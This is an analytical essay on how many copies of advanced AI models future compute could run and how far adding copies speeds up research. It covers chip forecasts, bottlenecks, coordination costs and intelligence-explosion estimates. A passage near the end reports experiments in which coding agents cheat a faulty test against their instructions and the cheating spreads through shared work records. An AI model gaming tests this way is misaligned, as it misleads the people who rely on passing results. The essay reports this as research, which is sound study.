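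The disagreement is over the best models. AI 2027 projects that superintelligent copies will produce 11 to 75 times as many tokens per H100-equivalent as Epoch AI expects from the frontier models of 2026. That would require a superintelligent model to use about as little compute per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro does now. Dean assumed that AI researchers would have made algorithms much more efficient by then, and that the copies would run mostly on chips specialised for inference.

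An 11-fold efficiency gain in a year is consistent with recent price declines, but those declines are for a fixed level of ability. Superintelligence would also require much more ability. If the developer had to use part of its efficiency gains to make the model larger, it would have fewer copies, slower copies, or less computing power for experiments.

How copies are converted into human workers can also reverse the comparison. Li and Bye count hours, which makes a million copies running nonstop equivalent to 4.2 million employees. Counting by thinking speed instead makes them equivalent to 210 million, which is within Epoch AI's range for all the frontier agents in the world.

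### How AI 2027's inputs have held up

Dean published the forecast in April 2025, so some of its inputs can now be compared with later figures. The table's forecast for OpenAI starts with the 460,000 H100-equivalents that Dean thought the company had at the end of 2024 and applies Dean's growth rate for the leading company, 3.4-fold a year.

| Input | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold, of which 12 to 16 million were working |
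| Growth in computing power sold, 2025 to 2026 | 2.3-fold | about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
| OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 1.74 million |
| Power needed by AI chips at the end of 2025 | 15 GW | over 10 GW |
| Spending on AI data centres in 2026 | $600 billion | AI capital spending close to $1 trillion a year by May |

The power figure comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), published in early January, which reported fewer chips than Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. The spending figure is from Epoch AI and may cover more than Dean's did.

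On the whole, the hardware forecast has been accurate or slightly low. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year from 20 million H100-equivalents, it will reach 125 million by the end of 2027, compared with Dean's forecast of 100 million. OpenAI would have about 20 million, the top of Dean's range, if its fleet kept growing 3.4-fold a year. OpenAI's spending on compute has recently been growing threefold a year, and Anthropic's fourfold.

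The assumption about the model is harder to check, because nobody has built a superintelligent system whose running cost could be measured. Dean warned that the parts of the forecast about how companies use their compute depend much more on the scenario than the hardware estimates do. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that their median forecasts were later. If the leading company's fleet continued to grow 3.4-fold a year, a model that arrived a year late and cost the same to run could start with 3.4 times as many copies.

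### Memory, factories and power

To keep up this growth, manufacturers have to expand several parts of the supply chain together. Dean expected makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to double their raw output each year, but put effective growth at 1.65-fold because newer memory stacks have more layers and are harder to make. He expected the same 1.65-fold growth in advanced packaging, the process that connects the memory to the processor. With a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip efficiency, the computing power produced would grow about 2.2-fold a year.

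In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of the most advanced processor production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, so output could grow a lot without new factories. By 2027, AI chips could use up to 40%, and Dean expected growth in chip production to slow to about 1.25-fold a year after that. If chip efficiency kept improving at the same rate, computing power would then grow 1.7-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take nearly four and a half years instead of just under three.

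Power demand rises more slowly than computing power because newer chips use less energy per operation. Dean expected data centres to need 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027, down from 750 in 2025. At 550 watts, the 83 million H100-equivalents estimated for Epoch AI's forecast would draw about 46 GW. A frontier agent would use between 270 and 1,400 watts, while an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro would use only 24 watts.

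That is a lot of power to supply in a few places, but it is not large compared with the whole US grid. Dean projected that AI would use 62 GW worldwide by the end of 2027, including about 50 GW in the United States, which is around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* argues that energy estimates based on training runs can miss the much larger demand from running many agents. That demand could help explain why AI companies are interested in nuclear power and even orbital data centres.

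### Construction time

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimated how long a company has to wait for new computing power at different levels of investment.

| Main task | Investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
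| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait. Investors also want to see a return on one stage before paying for the next, so a longer wait delays every later stage. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI's stock of computing power was growing about 2.2-fold a year and seemed likely to be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Allowing for longer waits moved that date to about 2035.

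The slowdown hasn't yet appeared in the leading companies' spending, which has grown faster than 2.2-fold a year. One reason may be that these companies can rent capacity that others have built, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. Dean's forecast relies heavily on the leading company using a larger share of the world's chips. That larger share accounts for a factor of four in the company's 40-fold increase in compute by December 2027, and growth in the world's chips accounts for the other factor of ten. A company can't raise its share forever, and once it stops, its fleet can grow only as fast as the world's.

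Individual projects can also beat the estimates. A data centre the size of the first stage of Colossus usually takes one to two years to build, but xAI built it in 122 days. Delays matter more when supply is growing quickly. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, each extra quarter between shipping a chip and switching it on cuts the number of working chips by about a fifth. With a two-quarter delay, the agents in Epoch AI's forecast for the end of 2027 could not all run until the middle of 2028.

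### Whether there are enough buyers

Li and Bye calculate that AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if only 20% of the computing power in Epoch AI's forecast served paying customers at current prices. The lower figure amounts to $26,000 a year for each knowledge worker in the United States, though customers elsewhere would pay part of it.

The middle of Epoch AI's ranges implies that each agent serving customers would have to bring in about $250,000 a year, or $28 an hour, day and night. This is less than a software engineer costs per hour, but the agent would have to find work worth that much around the clock, and customers would still have to pay people to check that work.

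Fast revenue growth makes this less far-fetched than it sounds. The leading developers' revenue has been growing fivefold a year. At that rate, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 and Epoch AI's range seven to twelve months later. Agents already bring in much of the new revenue. Quilici and colleagues report that business spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026.

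A reader of Li and Bye's article, Duane McMullen, objected to using current prices, since prices have been halving every quarter. Part of that fall doesn't reduce revenue, because a chip that runs four times as many copies at a quarter of the price earns the same. But in the illustration above, cheaper hardware and lower markups account for a 3.3-fold fall in price. If that continued for a year and customers bought only today's level of ability, revenue from the same capacity would drop to between $0.8 and $1.6 trillion.

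This gives developers another reason to use efficiency gains for better models, which they can sell at higher prices. If too few customers want even the better models, owners of finished data centres may cut prices to keep their chips busy, as long as the lower prices still cover electricity. The number of copies could then keep rising for a while, but the owners would have less reason to order the next generation of chips.

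## Whether twice as many copies do twice as much work

The conversions so far treat work as proportional to the number of copies. This is accurate for separate jobs. If a thousand copies translate a thousand documents a minute, two thousand copies translate two thousand, as long as there are enough documents. When many copies work on one project, such as a proof or a research programme, doubling their number usually produces less than twice the progress. But a developer that doubles its chips can also train a better model, which raises the output of every copy.

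### Increasing returns from training once

Epoch AI derives I × T^c, the formula used earlier to divide compute between training and inference, from two assumptions. The first is that a given model's output is proportional to inference compute (I), because twice as many copies do twice as much work. The second is that a developer can divide training compute (T) by x and keep output the same by multiplying I by x^c.

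The exchange works for any x, including x = T, so a developer with training compute T and inference compute I produces as much as one with training compute 1 and inference compute I × T^c. Output is proportional to inference compute, so it is proportional to I × T^c.

Doubling the number of chips doubles both inference compute (I) and training compute (T), which multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling either kind of compute alone doubles output, and doubling both quadruples it.

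In practice, training and inference compute can be traded for each other over only a few orders of magnitude. The result still holds if the two grow together, so that their ratio stays within that range. It must fail eventually, because every product needs some minimum amount of computing. No model can write an original token with less than about one FLOP, so at some point further training stops reducing the compute needed for a given kind of work.

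Epoch AI also considers an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and use them to train and run more AI. Under the equations for its example, with c = 1 and chips divided equally between training and inference, the chip stock first doubles in 1.05 units of time, then in 0.65, then in 0.43. It would become infinite after about 3.1 units. Epoch AI calls this a toy model, since chips never wear out and output keeps rising in proportion to the number of AI workers.

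That proportionality is the weakest part of the argument. The trade-off between training and inference shows only that output depends on I × T^c. If output instead grows as that product raised to a power λ (lambda), doubling all the chips multiplies it by 2^(λ(1+c)). With c = 1, output more than doubles whenever λ is above 0.5. It grows by a factor of about 3 if λ is 0.8, but only 1.5 if λ is 0.3. So adding compute can bring increasing returns even if adding copies of the same model brings diminishing ones. However, extra copies can start work immediately, while a better model has to be trained first.

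### Steps that have to happen in order

Some steps can't start until others have finished. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the resulting limit on speed. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work can go S times as fast, the whole project goes

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

times as fast. Speeding up 40% of the work 90-fold makes the whole project only about 65% faster.

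When n copies divide part of a project perfectly between them, they finish that part n times as fast as one copy would. Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days. Copies can share 90 days of that work, but the other 10 days consist of steps that each need the result of the one before. Ten copies would finish the project in 19 days, twenty in 14.5, a hundred in 10.9, and a million in just over 10.

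Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, not how much work the copies can do in total. A company with a thousand such projects could give one to each of a thousand copies and finish them all in 100 days with no loss of efficiency. The limit matters most when later projects depend on earlier ones, as they often do in research.

In AI research, many of the slow steps are experiments. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but shortening each one takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones models AI's effect on a field as depending on the share of research tasks AI performs,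 its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

### Duplicated effort

A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many of the same product, but if two research teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery adds almost nothing. Copies of one model are especially likely to duplicate each other's work if they start from the same instructions and can't see what the others are doing.

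Growth models usually represent duplicated work by making progress proportional to n^λ, where n is the number of researchers and λ is at most 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls λ the stepping-on-toes parameter. The table shows what λ implies if the copies are equally able and everything else stays the same.

| λ | Progress from twice as many copies | Copies needed to double progress | Progress from a million copies, compared with one | Progress from a million copies, compared with a thousand |
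|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 10 times as many | 63 times | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times as many | 1,000 times | 32 times |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | 2.4 times as many | 63,000 times | 250 times |

The last column is the most relevant to a company that already has a thousand researchers. Even there, changing λ from 0.3 to 0.8 changes the answer 30-fold. Data on past growth don't show which value is right because, as Tadepalli notes, they can't separate λ from the rate at which new ideas become harder to find.

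A low λ also favours fewer, faster copies. Under Steinhardt's theoretical rule, making each copy four times as fast cuts the number of copies by a factor of eight. If λ is 0.5, research then goes 1.4 times as fast, even though total output falls. If λ is 0.8, it slows by about a quarter. The break-even value is two thirds. These figures apply only to the thinking part of research, since a faster copy still has to wait for its experiments.

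In repeated sampling, many copies attempt the same problem separately and someone picks the best answer. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, a hundred copies have a 63% chance and two hundred have an 87% chance. With p at one in a million, doubling the copies from a hundred to two hundred almost exactly doubles the chance, from 0.01% to 0.02%. Extra attempts are therefore most useful on problems that the copies will probably fail to solve, provided that a correct answer is easy to recognise. Even then, sampling is an inefficient substitute for a better model at the exchange rates that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated.

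### Coordination costs

Copies can avoid duplication by telling each other what they are doing, but writing and reading the messages uses tokens. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of members who might message each other, and a team of 100 has 4,950. In the experiments in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), token use grew with the square of the number of agents, so doubling a team roughly quadrupled it. Performance could improve as the team grew, but then peaked and declined. On abstract algebra and formal logic, larger teams did worse, and the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell by about 27% between one agent and eight.

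*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested teams in which an agent lost nothing by helping another. Increasing the number of agents from 10 to 20 raised the total number of completed tasks for most models, but nearly all the models became less efficient because agents struggled to process requests and submit finished tasks in time. On the benchmark's measure of efficiency, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8% to 73.2% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.4% to 46.8%.

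Small teams can still gain from dividing a job. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that efficiency per agent in web development tasks rose at first and fell only when the team grew larger and coordination took up more of its effort.

A company can cut the number of messages by having every agent report to a coordinator. A hundred agents then need 100 links instead of 4,950. But the coordinator has to read all the reports, and each agent has to compress what it knows into a short message, which loses information. According to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a single agent avoids this loss because every step of its reasoning has access to everything it has done before.

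### Errors that copies share

Averaging many estimates, or taking a vote, improves accuracy when different people make different mistakes. Copies of one model have the same weights and therefore many of the same blind spots. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ (rho), the average of n copies is as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent estimates, and a million copies are worth only 5. The same problem affects checking, since a copy asked to review another's work may miss the very mistake that it would have made itself.

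Trammell thinks the lack of diversity among copies is a severe limitation today. Even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did. But neural networks are easier to modify than brains, so Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to build AI teams more diverse than human ones.

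Copies can also pick up errors from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with about 20,000 agents using six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

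Among agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record.

To test larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

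The effect depends heavily on the model and the situation. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and gave every agent a faulty test, so the results don't measure how common such cheating is in ordinary work.

The most obvious way to reduce duplication is to let agents read each other's work, but this can also spread cheating. If 7% of agents cheat independently, a company can expect about 70 bad results in every thousand. If the agents read each other's work, one cheat that the others accept can make most of the results bad at once. A company that counts only how many tasks pass the test wouldn't notice, because the cheats pass too.

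### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Trammell argues that the n^λ formula implausibly implies that a company can make research go as fast as it likes by adding enough copies. Today's engineers couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of them joined, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run more of the tests at once, but someone would have to build it first.

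Trammell uses "parallelisation technology" to mean the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and recombining work. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can handle. If a laboratory's tools can coordinate at most 100,000 agents on a project, adding another 900,000 adds no useful effort until the tools improve.

Once AI has automated research, the outcome depends on how quickly that ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

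1. Parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort. The ceiling doesn't matter, and the usual growth models still apply.
2. It improves more slowly than the supply of effort but faster than the technology being researched. Progress still accelerates explosively, but more slowly.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

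One reply is that copies should be much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same weights and background text, and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell accepts this, and expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together when machines take over the research. But the jump only raises the limit on that number, and a population of copies that keeps growing fast enough would reach the new limit too. Models that could exchange their internal states directly, instead of writing to each other, might raise the limit further, although their experiments would take just as long.

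Another reply is that the copies can get better as well as more numerous. A model with better judgement about which experiments to run needs fewer of them, and improving a copy's judgement creates no extra messages. Trammell agrees that this could speed up research a great deal, as could copies being unlikely to leave a laboratory to start a competitor. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, yet this follows from models that treat many weak researchers as equal to one strong one.

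These replies weaken the case for a low ceiling but don't show where the ceiling is. Trammell suggests measuring it by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. The experiment would have to separate the effect of group size from the increasing difficulty of finding further improvements.

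### Copies that make room for more copies

AI research is unusual because its results can increase the number of researchers. If copies find a way to run the model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, argues that this feedback could outweigh diminishing returns and make progress accelerate without any new chips.

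In their example, an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can therefore run two researchers. The pace after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | progress slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | steady exponential growth |
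| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | progress accelerates |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to eight months, after which the model gives infinite progress. Real progress would run into physical limits first.

Eth and Davidson use r for the number of times software doubles in efficiency or ability when the total research effort so far doubles once. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If r is 3, each doubling of software takes 37% less time than the last, and if r is 0.7, it takes 35% more.

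The example assumes that two researchers write twice as many useful papers as one. If λ is 0.5 instead, they write only 1.41 times as many. The accelerating case would then have doubling times of 2, 2.1 and 2.25 months, so progress would slow down. But duplication doesn't refute the argument, because estimates of r based on past growth already include duplication among human researchers. Those estimates would be too high if copies duplicated each other's work more than people do, or if a much larger population reached Trammell's ceiling.

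Eth and Davidson's best guess from past data was an r of 1 to 4. They lowered it to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments. They thought copies could partly make up for a fixed supply by designing better experiments and drawing conclusions from smaller ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Training each new generation could also take months, although a developer could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs.

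*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives more weight to experiments. If computing for experiments accounts for two thirds of research input, adding researchers increases only the remaining third, which cuts the return by a factor of about three, to below 1. On that assumption, a million copies sharing a fixed supply of experimental computing would do only 100 times as much research as one.

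Tadepalli's more recent estimate has two conditions. AI must become more efficient quickly enough to keep increasing the supply of automated research, and take over new research tasks quickly enough that the tasks left to people don't hold back the rest. The first condition has the form λη > β, where η measures how strongly better technology raises efficiency and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas.

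Tadepalli estimates from data on recent progress that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The return on efficiency is therefore 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The return on new tasks is 3.45. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases.

The answer depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. If hardware time per task fell 3.9-fold a year, the illustrative rate used in the discussion of prices, the return on efficiency would be about 1.6 instead of 1.07. On the other hand, Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing needed for experiments.

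Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, come closer to measuring what AI currently adds. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of model ability, raises AI research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback is therefore probably too weak to sustain acceleration now, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger.

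### Which work divides well

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving every arrangement the same total compute. On financial analysis tasks that split easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On web browsing, a team whose members talked directly to each other did 9.2% better. On planning in a game, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

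Because total compute was fixed, each agent in a team had a smaller budget than the single agent. The tests therefore show when it helps to split a fixed amount of compute, not how much a company gains by adding more. Extra chips could reduce the losses by giving each agent a full budget, but the steps would still depend on each other. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent could already complete more than about 45% of the tasks, since there was less left to gain from help.

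Agents that worked separately and pooled their results unchecked amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work first. This favours work that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect AI to speed up tasks such as optimising inference more than the design of new model architectures, because testing an architecture costs more.

Mathematics suits large groups particularly well because copies can try many approaches at once and a proof-checking program can reject the wrong ones. The largest known example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem*, about 10,000 agents worked on it largely autonomously for 88 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*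 (2026) reports that the agents ran on an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra and that the run cost millions of dollars.

That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for one copy running without a break. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* reports an output of 130 billion tokens, and another 17 hours spent turning the proof into a form a computer could check. Each agent wrote an average of 34 to 41 tokens a second, depending on whether the token count includes those 17 hours. The agents must therefore have been working nearly all the time, but the figures don't measure how much of that work was duplicated or useless.

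The agents may also have had a head start. Scientific American reported that their solution used a method similar to one that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been developing. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted the method, which OpenAI denies. If the agents did begin with a promising approach, the 88 hours don't include all the time spent finding it, and that search may be the hardest part of the work to divide among agents.

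OpenAI would have to repeat the attempt with fewer agents to find out what the last few thousand contributed. If 5,000 agents needed 176 hours, the work would have divided almost perfectly. If they needed 100 hours, doubling their number would have saved only 12 hours.
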